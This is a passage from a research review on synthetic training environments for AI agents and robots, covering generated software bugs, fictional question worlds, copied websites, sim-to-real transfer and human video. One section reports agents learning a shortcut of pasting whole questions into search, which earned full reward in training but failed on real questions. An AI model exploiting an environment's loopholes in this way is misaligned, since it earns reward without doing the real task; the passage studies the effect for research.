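| Scale-SWE (Zhao and colleagues) | 100,000 | Real | By a model | Mostly generated |

Training on SWE-Gym improved agents by up to 19 percentage points on two versions of SWE-bench, and an agent trained on SWE-smith solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. These results come from different models and teachers, so they don't show which kind of task is better for training.

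The way a team creates bugs also affects how much agents learn from them. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked agents to add features to existing programs and kept the cases where the agents accidentally broke a test. Training on 1,200 of these accidental bugs gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. Bugs inserted on purpose are often small local changes, whereas accidental ones can involve several parts of a program, as they do when human programmers make them.

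*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took its bug patterns from real fixes. A fix turns faulty code into correct code, so reversing it gives an example of how correct code goes wrong. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 13,407 reversed fixes from 688 repositories, then used it to put bugs into other programs. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the model describes the bug in words and another model makes the change. The table shows how many of the resulting tasks two existing models could solve. For the two prompting methods, the same 9-billion-parameter model produced the bugs without this training.

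| Source of the tasks | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real issues) | 69.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSWE (designed by experts) | 24.3% | 54.4% |
| Model prompted to insert a bug | 40.2% | 77.8% |
| Model prompted to rewrite the code | 38.5% | 70.9% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 31.7% | 48.5% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 16.8% | 33.2% |

Three software engineers also compared the manufactured bugs with real ones from the same code, and judged which they would be more likely to see at work. They chose the manufactured bug in 55.9% of cases for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. A perfect imitation would score about 50%, so a higher figure means the bugs looked more typical than real ones, which isn't quite the same as being realistic. Difficulty is also an ambiguous measure, since a task can be hard merely because its description is vague. Neither result establishes that an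 agent learns more from these bugs than from real ones.

### Agents that set their own bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model in two roles. In the first, the model explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, inserts a bug and weakens the tests so they no longer detect it. In the second, it must repair the code, with only the removed test lines to describe what the program should do. A failed repair can become the starting point for a new, more complex bug.

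The reward for inserting a bug depends on s, the fraction of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks;
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or none does;
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

A bug earns 0.55 if a quarter of the repair attempts succeed, and −0.35 if three quarters do. This rule favours hard but solvable bugs, whereas DreamGym's task generator preferred tasks that the agent solved half the time. As the model gets better at repairs, it has to create harder bugs to earn the same reward.

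The agent improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outperformed a comparison agent that used the same settings and repositories but practised on human-written issues with their tests. Both benchmarks use problem descriptions in ordinary language, which the self-taught agent had never seen in this training. A version that stopped inventing bugs and practised only on earlier ones did worse. This supports Silver and Sutton's argument that an agent outgrows a fixed supply of tasks.

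This is good evidence that coding agents can learn without human-written tasks, but the method still depends heavily on human records. People wrote the programs and the test files that the bugs have to break. One of the two ways of inserting bugs is to undo past changes from the repository's history. When the team simply asked the model for bugs instead, it made superficial one-line changes that taught the agent little. Wei and colleagues make a similar point by imagining someone who can interact only with the Python interpreter. That person might learn everything about the language, but not what programmers have put into large real programs.

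Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, also did without existing repositories. They used strong language models to generate the projects, tasks and tests, which allowed for tasks other than bug fixing, such as writing a whole library. Their agents performed about as well as earlier ones after training on significantly fewer trajectories. However, the language models were trained on human code, so the method still relied indirectly on human records.

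### Why office work is harder to convert

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists variety, objective checks and large volume as requirements for training data in programming. Pull requests can meet all three because a good one combines a description, a change and tests. An archived expense report shows the final figures, but it has no tests and doesn't show the state of the accounting database beforehand. A company with old backups could in principle restore that state. It would still need a rule for which final states are correct, and the accounting staff may follow much of that rule by habit without having written it down.

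*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes obstacles to having agents practice on live websites. Tasks expire when dates pass or pages change, and many sites restrict automated visitors. Some of the most useful tasks require a login or end in an irreversible action, such as a purchase. Outsiders also can't access the site's database, so a grader has to judge success from screenshots. A code repository has none of these problems, since anyone can copy, run and reset it.

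### Fictional worlds generated by rules

If no suitable software exists, a developer can have a language model write the environment. In *Endless Terminals*, a 2026 project by Gandhi and colleagues, a model writes command-line tasks and the computer grades each attempt by running it. This is more reliable than having another model judge the attempt, although the model that writes the tasks limits how varied and difficult they can be. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an environment could work without any language model or human-written data.

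In one experiment, a program generated a world of 1,000 fictional people in 100 family trees, with friendships, birth dates, jobs and hobbies. Each person had one encyclopedia-style article made from a template. The program also generated questions, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" Answering that one takes three "hops", or links from one person to another, and the longest questions take seven. For each question, the program wrote a formal query that finds every correct answer in the underlying data, so the grading is exact.

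The agent sees only the question and can search for up to ten turns before it has to answer. Each search query returns the three closest articles. Kabra and colleagues trained four small models with Group Relative Policy Optimization on about 55,000 of these questions, with eight attempts at each. The reward was the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it found.

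They tested the agents on six benchmarks that require combining facts from several documents. Three of them (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) use Wikipedia as it was in 2018. FRAMES uses articles from 2023 and has questions of up to 15 hops. SynthWorlds-RM uses real facts from January 2025, and SynthWorlds-SM has the same questions with invented names.

All four models improved on all six benchmarks. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 16.8 to 55.8, and Phi-4-mini, which gained the least overall, rose from 36.1 to 47.6. No article in the training world contained a true statement about anything on these tests, so the agents can only have learned how to search. They also did as well in a newly generated fictional world as in the one they had trained on, so they had not simply memorised the family trees.

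### Fictional questions compared with real ones

For comparison, the team trained the same models on 55,000 real questions from NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the searchable text. The table gives F1 scores for the two Qwen models from one training run per dataset. Standard errors are about 1 to 2 points.

| Benchmark | 3B, untrained | 3B, fictional | 3B, real | 7B, untrained | 7B, fictional | 7B, real |
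|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds-RM | 17.7 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds-SM | 9.9 | 34.8 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 12.6 | 27.6 | 21.3 | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

Training on real data gave higher scores on the three benchmarks that share its Wikipedia snapshot. Averaged over two training runs, the smaller Qwen model scored 56.7 on these benchmarks after training on real data and 52.2 after training on fictional data. Fictional data gave higher scores on the three newer benchmarks, where the averages in the table are 32.8 for fictional data and 28.0 for real data.

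Kabra and colleagues conclude that fictional training holds up better when the facts change, but the individual scores support a narrower claim. On SynthWorlds-RM, which is new but has real facts, training on real data still scored slightly higher with both models. Training on fictional data scored higher on SynthWorlds-SM, which is itself fictional, and on FRAMES. The FRAMES result is more interesting, but it may be due to practice with longer chains of reasoning, which FRAMES requires. The fictional training questions take up to seven hops, while those in HotpotQA take two. Training on real questions with seven hops would show whether the fictional facts or the longer chains made the difference.

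The reversal also didn't occur with Llama and Phi, for which the advantage of real data shrank on the newer benchmarks but did not disappear. The case for fictional data therefore rests partly on its low cost. A program can generate any number of such questions for almost nothing, and most of the improvement over the untrained models didn't require real data.

### A test for memorised facts

The two SynthWorlds benchmarks together measure how much an agent relies on memory. Their questions have the same structure and differ only in whether the names are real, so an agent that relied entirely on its searches should do equally well on both. A higher score on the version with real names suggests that the agent already knew some of the facts.

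The untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 8 points higher on the real version than on the fictional one. Training on real questions widened this gap to 11 points, while training on fictional questions reduced it to zero. During training on real questions, an agent can earn rewards by recalling what it read about Wikipedia subjects in pretraining. Recall never works in the fictional world, so every reward there comes from searching. The effect was weaker for the other model families. After training on fictional questions, the gap was still 3.8 points for Llama and 8.4 for Phi.

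Relying on memory can help, and it probably contributed to the higher scores of agents trained on real data on the older benchmarks. It becomes a problem when the facts have changed or were never public. An agent that files expense reports has to look up this year's limits even if it remembers limits from an old document.

### Questions that taught a harmful shortcut

Kabra and colleagues also varied the questions to find out what makes such an environment useful. One version added comparisons, such as asking which of two people is older. Another added constraints, so that a question might ask for a friend whose hobby is reading. Both versions made the questions more complicated while keeping the grader exact.

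Training on comparison questions helped agents answer such questions in the real benchmarks, especially the Llama model, which had been weak at them. Agents trained on questions with constraints, such as a particular birth date or occupation, did worse than those trained on simple chains. These details are so distinctive that an agent can often find the right article at once by pasting the entire question into the search tool, which earns it full marks without working out the chain of people.

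The habit persisted outside the fictional world, where questions rarely contain such distinctive details. One benchmark question asks which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The agent trained with constraints searched for the whole question, then for five slight variations of it, and answered with one of the performer's own songs. The agent trained on plain chains searched first for the performer, Julian Lennon, then for the song McCartney wrote for him, and correctly answered "Hey Jude".

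The environment allowed an easier method than the real task does, but the agent's answers in training were correct, so this wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense. The team had earlier removed all questions beginning with "how many" to avoid a related problem, because an agent can score well on those by guessing.

### Copies of websites

Awadallah and colleagues at Microsoft built environments for tasks that agents can't safely practise on live sites. They first recorded people using the kind of site they wanted to copy. A coding agent turned the recordings into a specification and then into a working website with its own database, and people reviewed the result over three to five rounds. The team built six sites this way, for email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, accommodation and scheduling.

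A language model proposed tasks after inspecting each site and its database. To grade a task that changes data, a program compares the database before and after the attempt, and a language model judges whether the difference matches the task. This method is much closer to the tests in a code repository than a judgment from screenshots would be. For tasks that only ask for information, the grader has a stored answer.

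GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and the team kept trajectories that passed separate checks for correctness, efficiency and asking the user's permission at the right moments. They then trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes to imitate these trajectories and others from live sites, producing a family of agents called Fara-1.5. Trajectories from live sites made up 60% of the training data, and those from the copied sites made up 12.8%. The table shows the success rates on new tasks within the six sites.

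| Agent | Email | Calendar | Streaming | Machine learning | Accommodation | Scheduling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B (previous version, live sites only) | 16.4% | 11.6% | 21.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% | 34.3% | 18.8% |
| Fara-1.5, 9B | 77.3% | 77.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% | 56.0% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (the teacher) | 81.7% | 81.9% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 79.4% |

The 9-billion-parameter agent came within eight points of its teacher. Fara-7B's poor results suggest that practice on the open web doesn't prepare a small agent for work behind a login, although the two agents also differ in their underlying model and the quality of their other training data. Since Fara-1.5 had trained on the same six sites, these results don't show how it would do on other sites.

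A separate experiment tested whether training on copies of websites helps a model use the real ones. The team copied four public sites, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on trajectories from the copies, and tested it on the live sites. The baseline was the same model with a small amount of training on unrelated sites.

| Live site | Baseline | With training on the copies | Full Fara-1.5, 9B |
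|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% | 89.8% |

The model gained 10 points despite differences in layout, advertisements and loading times between the copies and the live sites, so the copies were good enough to be useful. It is harder to tell how good they were, because the model trained on them also had more training overall. A fairer baseline would have had an equal number of extra trajectories, either from the live sites or from copies of unrelated sites. The test also used public sites, where agents can practise without copies. Awadallah and colleagues think copies are mainly useful for tasks that need a login or can't be undone, but they have no results on live sites for those tasks.

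The copies also depended on existing records. The human recordings showed what each site did, and the coding agent supplied general knowledge of how websites work. As with a learned simulator, a fairly small number of recordings can then produce as many new trajectories as needed. But Awadallah and colleagues warn that more trajectories from the same few sites can't replace a variety of sites.

### Finding and repairing broken environments

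When a language model writes a website without human review, much of it doesn't work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites with 15 to 30 pages each, for shopping, banking, healthcare and other domains. The average site had 12.4 defects, and 48.6% of the tasks were possible to complete. People who tried the tasks completed 36.9% of them.

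The team distinguishes four kinds of defect:

- structural defects, such as a link that leads nowhere;
- semantic defects, such as placeholder text where a price should be;
- inconsistencies, such as a product with different prices on two pages;
- infeasible tasks, such as a form with no working submit button.

Programs check links and database fields, and language models look for problems that take more understanding to detect. A repair step then corrects the affected parts, and the cycle repeats. A task passes only if the system can find a sequence of actions that completes it. After repair, sites averaged 3.3 defects, 94.8% of tasks were feasible, and people completed 91.4%. Simple automatic rules alone had raised the feasible share to only 53.2%.

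In the finished sites, fixed code handles scrolling, navigation and typing. When an action should change stored data, such as placing an order, a language model proposes the change, and a program rejects it if it touches the wrong fields or breaks a rule. In a comparison with a reference version, this design gave the right state 96.3% of the time, against 97.1% for a language model that simulated every step, and it used 83% fewer tokens. A version that never changed stored data was right only 71.5% of the time.

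Because the stored data is visible to the grader, it can also reward partial progress. Each task has a list of conditions, and Ψ is the weighted share that the current state satisfies. The reward for a step is

r = (1 if the task is complete) + 0.5 × (change in Ψ) − 0.2 × (1 if the site rejects the action) − 0.01

If an expense report has four equally weighted conditions, an agent that satisfies one of them receives a reward of 0.125, minus a 0.01 penalty for the step. If the agent fills in a field and then clears it, it loses the 0.125, so it can't accumulate rewards by repeating these two actions.

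Zhang and colleagues trained a very small policy, with under 10 million parameters, and tested it on three outside benchmarks. These included MiniWoB++, a set of short browser exercises, and 180 WebArena tasks that work in a text-only interface.

| Training environment | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Verified sites, reward only at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
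| Verified sites, rewards for progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The full method beat training on unverified sites by 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points. Verification explains only part of this. With rewards only at the end of a task, verified sites produced gains of 2.3, 7.6 and 9.6 points, and the 2.3-point gain is within the margin of error. Verification and rewards for progress depend on each other, though, since a reward for progress is misleading if the site's data is wrong.

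### Which features have to be realistic

Zhang and colleagues also put individual defects back into repaired sites and measured how much worse the trained agents became. Odd content was the most common defect in the original sites but usually did little harm. Infeasible tasks were rarer and did the most damage because, like the invented rejections in the previous section, they penalise correct actions. Errors in stored data were also harmful because they led to wrong rewards, even when the agent could still move around the site.

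This fits the results from the fictional worlds, where the articles read nothing like Wikipedia and every fact was invented. The most important requirements for learning a general skill are that actions have the right kind of consequences, that the site keeps track of them, and that the grader checks the outcome as well as the look of the page. Appearance and content matter more when an agent has to learn a particular site. The copies of Apple's and GitHub's sites presumably helped because they reproduced the sites' main features.

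The easiest way to succeed in training must also work in the real task, which is harder to check than whether the environment is correct. The environment with the constraint questions had no broken parts and its answers were exact, but it still taught agents a bad habit. Repair tools like those of Zhang and colleagues would not have detected this problem. So far, the only reliable check is to test the agent outside its training environment. Li and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have good methods for checking an environment's correctness but have done much less on measuring its fidelity, diversity and complexity.

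Small models may also gain more from such environments than leading models would. A 3-billion-parameter model can improve a lot by learning to split a question into parts, which a leading model already does. In the Qwen team's search experiments, described in the previous section, the larger agent also gained far less than the smaller one. Results from one small model may not apply even to another of the same size. In the fictional worlds, the Qwen models learned to search more often when a question had more hops, Llama did so only up to a point, and Phi did not.

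The tasks were short as well. The fictional worlds allowed ten turns in training, and the verified websites allowed at most 40 actions. Fara-1.5 succeeded less often on tasks that took more steps, at every model size. Longer jobs are also more likely to run into a defect in the environment. If 94.8% of short tasks are feasible and defects are independent, a job of ten such tasks is feasible only about 59% of the time.

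## Evidence from robots and vehicles

If a copied website adds up an invoice wrongly, its developers can find and fix the faulty line of code. A simulated kitchen is always slightly wrong, because no program exactly reproduces the friction of a real drawer or the softness of a real sponge. Even so, roboticists have for many years trained policies in simulation and then tested them on real machines. They call the loss in performance on the real machine the sim-to-real gap. The gap is now small for walking and larger for handling objects, and several companies are trying to avoid it by making very large new recordings of people using their hands.

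### Practice in a physics simulator

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move. At each step it takes the position and speed of every object, applies the robot's motor command, works out which surfaces touch and how hard they push on each other, and returns the state a fraction of a second later. A renderer then produces what the robot's cameras and other sensors would register. Both the simulator and the renderer depend on numbers that people have to estimate, such as masses, friction, motor delays and lighting.

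A policy that practises with one set of estimates may come to depend on their errors. Domain randomisation therefore changes the numbers between rollouts. Let ξ be one complete set of them, p(ξ) the distribution from which the designers draw it, and R(π, ξ) the total reward that policy π can expect in a simulator with those settings. Training looks for the policy that maximises the average:

E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

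A walking robot might practise on simulated floors ranging from icy to rubbery, carrying up to five kilograms on its back. A real floor within that range is then one more variation. But choosing the range takes judgment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that very wide ranges produce cautious policies, and that a range containing the true value helps little if training rarely samples near it.

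In 2019, OpenAI used an automatic version of this method to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Its program widened each range whenever the policy did well enough within it. The hand got the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice, according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*. It solved cubes that needed 15 turns in six of ten trials, and the hardest cubes, which needed 26, in two. The cube contained sensors, and a conventional program chose the turns, so the policy only had to learn to carry them out.

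### Why walking transfers more easily

The laws of mechanics describe a walking robot well because it is mostly a set of stiff parts and its feet touch the ground in only a few places. The robot can also often correct a slightly misplaced foot at the next step. Simulation is also fast. The simulator Isaac Gym runs the physics and the training on the same graphics processor, which makes it 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier systems, and researchers have used it to train four-legged robots to walk in minutes.

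Motors were a weak point in simulators because a real motor doesn't deliver exactly the force it is commanded to. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a small network on measurements to predict the actual force, and added it to the simulator. According to *Physical AI*, policies for legged robots trained with such corrections and randomised conditions now routinely transfer to the real world without further training there. This approach still uses some real data, but to correct the simulator rather than to show the robot how to walk.

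Handling objects is harder to simulate. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, writes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. The difficulties come from contact, deformation and vision.

Simulators simplify contact between objects, which can cause errors. MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, lets objects overlap slightly to keep its equations easy to solve. This is harmless in many tasks, but a simulated part may slide into a tight hole where a real one would jam. A robot trained with RL may then learn movements that work only because of this error. Soft objects such as cloth require more complicated models and a measurement of each material's stiffness.

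Vision has become less of an obstacle. SplatSim renders simulated scenes from scans of real ones, and policies trained only on its images succeeded in 86% of real attempts, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. In another study, of a robot pushing an object across a table, making the physics more accurate helped more than making the images more realistic.

Engineers can also mistake one kind of error for another. *Physical AI* gives the example of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the robots reach and grip the handle correctly, but the drawer sticks. The simulated drawer opens easily, so the fault is probably in the simulator's model of the drawer. Measurements of the pulling force reveal a soft-close mechanism missing from the model, which randomising the friction would not have added.

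### More variety or more real data

Training on simulated and real trajectories together can reduce the gap. Maddukuri and colleagues found that adding simulated data improved the real-world performance of a robot arm and a humanoid by 38% on average, and still helped with 400 real demonstrations. In the pushing study, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data was scarce, but the gains from adding more simulated data levelled off unless the real data grew too.

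Training in more varied scenes can also help more than training in a more faithful copy of the real one. Dai and colleagues trained some policies in a close replica of one real scene and others in a set of "digital cousins", scenes that keep the layout and the ways of gripping or opening objects but differ in detail. In the real scene, policies trained in the replica succeeded 25% of the time, and those trained in the cousins succeeded 90%.

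Several recent projects used no real robot trajectories for training. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained policies on 1.7 million simulated trajectories, and they could move unfamiliar objects and open doors in real rooms. A model pretrained on 630,000 simulated trajectories from the InternData-A1 project matched π₀, a well-known robot model pretrained largely on data from real robots. *SimVLA* (2026) tested robots that move around while handling objects. Its policy completed 54.4% of each task on average and beat π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, even after π₀.₅ had learned from 50 real demonstrations in the same setting.

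These results weaken the view that handling objects always requires real demonstrations, but they don't remove the need for real data. Policies trained in simulation do best when success depends mainly on shape and position, as in picking things up, and less is known about tasks that depend on force. Policies described as "zero-shot", meaning they had no real-world training on the robot, also often rely on real data in other ways. Developers may have used it to measure friction, scan rooms, pretrain the vision system or choose the best version of the policy.

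### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data, which many people and machines had collected in under a year. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to give a general-purpose robot as much data as ChatGPT.

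The first figure can be checked by assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token. At that rate, reading 17 trillion tokens without a break would take about 97,000 years. Reading the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take about 1,700 years, or 15 million hours. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which language model is used for comparison.

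The conclusion also rests on some doubtful assumptions. One is that an hour of reading is equal to an hour of robot data, although the two have only their length in common. Another is that robots must learn everything from robot data, while many robot models start from a vision-language model that can already recognise objects and interpret instructions. The conclusion also leaves out simulation and human video, which Goldberg considers too inaccurate for handling objects, and it depends on data collection never speeding up.

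The last assumption failed within months. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, with 10,000 more hours arriving each week, or 59 years of data per calendar year. It claims in a heading that robotics is "no longer limited by data". At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take about 1,700 years, so the claim is right only if robots need far less data than Goldberg's comparison suggests.

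Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to wait that long. He proposes putting robots to work on narrow tasks, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and collecting data while they work. Ambi's sorting machines have recorded 22 years of data in four years this way, from more than 100 million parcels. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, and its main weakness, as Construction Physics points out, is that working robots repeat much the same task in much the same conditions.

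### Recording people instead of robots

Recording people is much cheaper than teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a program stores its movements. Fifty people at 13 institutions spent a year collecting the 350 hours in DROID, a well-known teleoperation dataset. Generalist instead gave people low-cost wearable devices that record what their hands do in homes, warehouses and factories. It used no robot data to pretrain GEN-0 or its successor, GEN-1. GEN-1, released in April 2026, was pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of these recordings, then trained on about one hour of robot data for each task.

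| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is good evidence that recordings of people can teach robots. The change from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because the company also added RL, human guidance and new methods for running the model. The company acknowledges that other tasks it tried have not reached 99%.

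The company also measured how performance depends on the amount of pretraining data, D. The error in predicting the next action on a new task followed a power law,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D_c and α are constants fitted to each task. Models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as data increased, while those with six or seven billion continued. Prediction error is an imperfect guide to success, as the driving experiments on causal confusion showed, but in blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining also led to more completed tasks.

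Other teams have found similar curves using first-person video from cameras that people wear. In *EgoScale* (2026), the error fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of hours, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours:

L = a − b ln D

Within the measured range, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, and this trend also predicted how well a real robot would do. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the error can't fall below zero.

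Dyna Robotics (2026) used the most data, with over a million hours of first-person video for a model called DYNA-2. According to topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the total score on 14 tasks, after additional training on robot data, was:

| Hours of human video | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

The company describes the improvement as smooth and predictable. That is roughly true of the total score but not of every task. The robot never managed to turn the key of a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of video, but it succeeded 90% of the time with a million. Improvement also requires much more data. The total score rises by 11 points on average for each tenfold increase, so the 10 million hours the company hopes to reach would bring it to about 64% if the trend continued.

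Studies disagree on how useful human video is compared with robot data. *Zeva-Ego* (2026) started with a model that solved 63.8% of tasks on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark. Training on 10,000 hours of human video raised this to 75.3%, and training on 2,000 hours of robot demonstrations raised it to 74.7%, so an hour of robot demonstrations helped about as much as four to five hours of video. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes another project, HumanScale, where human data sometimes worked better than the same number of hours of robot data. Differences in how varied the data was may explain part of this disagreement. In an earlier experiment with handheld grippers, Lin and colleagues found that performance in new places rose with the number of environments and objects in the training data, while more demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough data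 in one afternoon to reach about 90% success on two tasks with new objects in new places.

Robot data is still needed alongside human data. In *Motus2* (2026), a robot with human-like hands failed every attempt at five tasks without pretraining on human video. It succeeded in 51% of attempts with that pretraining, and in 84% when a further stage of general robot data was added. All three versions also learned from demonstrations of the tasks on the robot itself. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π₀ and π₀.₅, also asks customers to upload data from their own robots for fine-tuning (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). However, the amount of robot data needed for each task is falling. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports 59% success on ten short tasks after the model had seen a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and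 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. For some tasks, the demonstration could come from a simulator, although the pretraining data contained no simulation.

These results also suggest a third option besides simulation and existing records, which is to record new data for training. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, but Generalist's data comes from people who wore its devices to record it. The company found it easier to collect suitable recordings this way than to extract actions from existing video.

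### Generated and converted video

Developers can record less data by having a model generate the rest. NVIDIA's DreamGen, described in *Physical AI*, trains a video generator on recordings of the target robot, then uses it to generate videos of that robot doing other things. An inverse dynamics model infers the robot's actions in these videos so that they can be used for imitation learning. The robot data covered a single task, picking up and placing objects in one room, but the humanoid learned 22 new behaviours. Most of what it learned about pouring or folding must have come from the ordinary video the generator had already been trained on.

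Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, start with a video of a person doing the actual task. Their system, RoboTryOn, replaces the person's arms and hands with the robot's in a few selected frames, generates the movement between those frames, and infers the robot's joint commands. For each of four simple tasks, they had 50 teleoperated demonstrations and 50 human videos. For each of seven new tasks, including pouring and lifting a box with both hands, they had only 50 human videos. The table gives success rates on two robots, with 28 attempts per task.

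| Training data | OpenArm, four known tasks | OpenArm, seven new tasks | RB-Y1, four known tasks | RB-Y1, seven new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation only | 47.3% | 3.1% | 69.6% | 1.0% |
| With human video, robot drawn over the person (Masquerade) | 67.9% | 8.2% | 63.4% | 7.7% |
| With human video, converted by RoboTryOn | 75.9% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 46.9% |
| Converted video only | 57.1% | 48.5% | 60.7% | 40.3% |

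Averaged over both robots, success on the new tasks rose from 2% to 60%. The older method used the same videos and barely helped, so most of the gain came from better conversion. The result in the last row still depends on robot data, because the models that converted the videos had learned from the teleoperated demonstrations. A video also doesn't show how firmly a hand is gripping, which limits the method to tasks where a typical grip is enough. On the tasks where the two could be compared, converted video matched teleoperation at about a third of the cost.

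Video models can also serve as learned simulators. *DreamDojo* (2026) trained one on 44,000 hours of first-person video. VLAW improves its simulator with recordings of the robot's own attempts, then trains a policy on simulated attempts. That policy's success rate was 11.6% higher than that of one trained directly on the successful attempts in the same recordings. One likely reason is that the simulator can also learn from failures, which a policy trained by imitation has to discard. But a video model trained only on successful demonstrations tends to predict that every action will succeed, so the recordings have to include some failures.

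### Driving

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 10 million miles on roads by 2019 and 10 billion in simulation, according to Construction Physics. That is 1,000 simulated miles for every real one, but the ratio doesn't show how much each source contributed to the cars' skill. Most ordinary miles teach a competent driver nothing, while a simulated mile can repeat a near-collision with small changes. Developers also use some simulated miles for testing rather than training. To measure what simulation contributed, researchers would have to train the same policy with and without the simulated miles and compare the two versions on real roads.

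The two sources seem suited to different parts of the problem. A simulator can calculate a car's own motion fairly easily, but the behaviour of other people is harder to predict. If the simulator replays a recorded junction and the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the driver behind will carry on as if nothing had changed. A better simulator needs a model of how drivers react, which has to come from observations of real traffic. Real roads also keep producing situations nobody anticipated. Goldberg notes that Waymo's cars still rely on remote human operators when they meet something unfamiliar.

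Cars can record driving data as they travel, so it costs far less than demonstrations of manual work. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how traffic would move and to plan a route through it. As they increased computing power, prediction error fell along a power law and performance in simulated driving improved. FDM-1 needed less than an hour of driving data to steer around a block, but most of the added difficulty of running a taxi service comes from rare events.

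### What carries over to software agents

The main obstacle for robots disappears when a developer can run the real program, because the next-state error in the simulation lemma is then zero for everything the code determines. This requires having the code. Developers who build a learned simulator from screen recordings have to estimate how the program behaves, much as roboticists have to estimate friction.

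An hour of recorded human activity should also be more useful for training software agents than for training robots. A robot's hands differ from a person's, so RoboTryOn needs three models to turn one into the other, but a software agent can use the same screen, mouse and keyboard as the employee it imitates.

People and organisations are harder to simulate than objects or programs. A manager may ask why a taxi cost 42 euros, forget to answer, or approve the expense report because the employee explained it well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing users in a customer service benchmark. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users, which the paper describes as an "easy mode". The models gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction, and the benchmark's automatic scores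 were only weakly related to how people rated the service.

Domain randomisation could in principle help here by giving agents practice with simulated managers who are impatient, vague or mistaken. But it works only if the range of simulated behaviour includes what real managers do, and prompting 31 polite models in different ways may produce managers who differ little except in how they are polite. Roboticists set their ranges by measuring real friction. The equivalent for office work is a record of how real customers and managers respond. That record has to include responses to an agent's mistakes, which existing archives of human work don't contain.

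## Measurements of how much action data is needed

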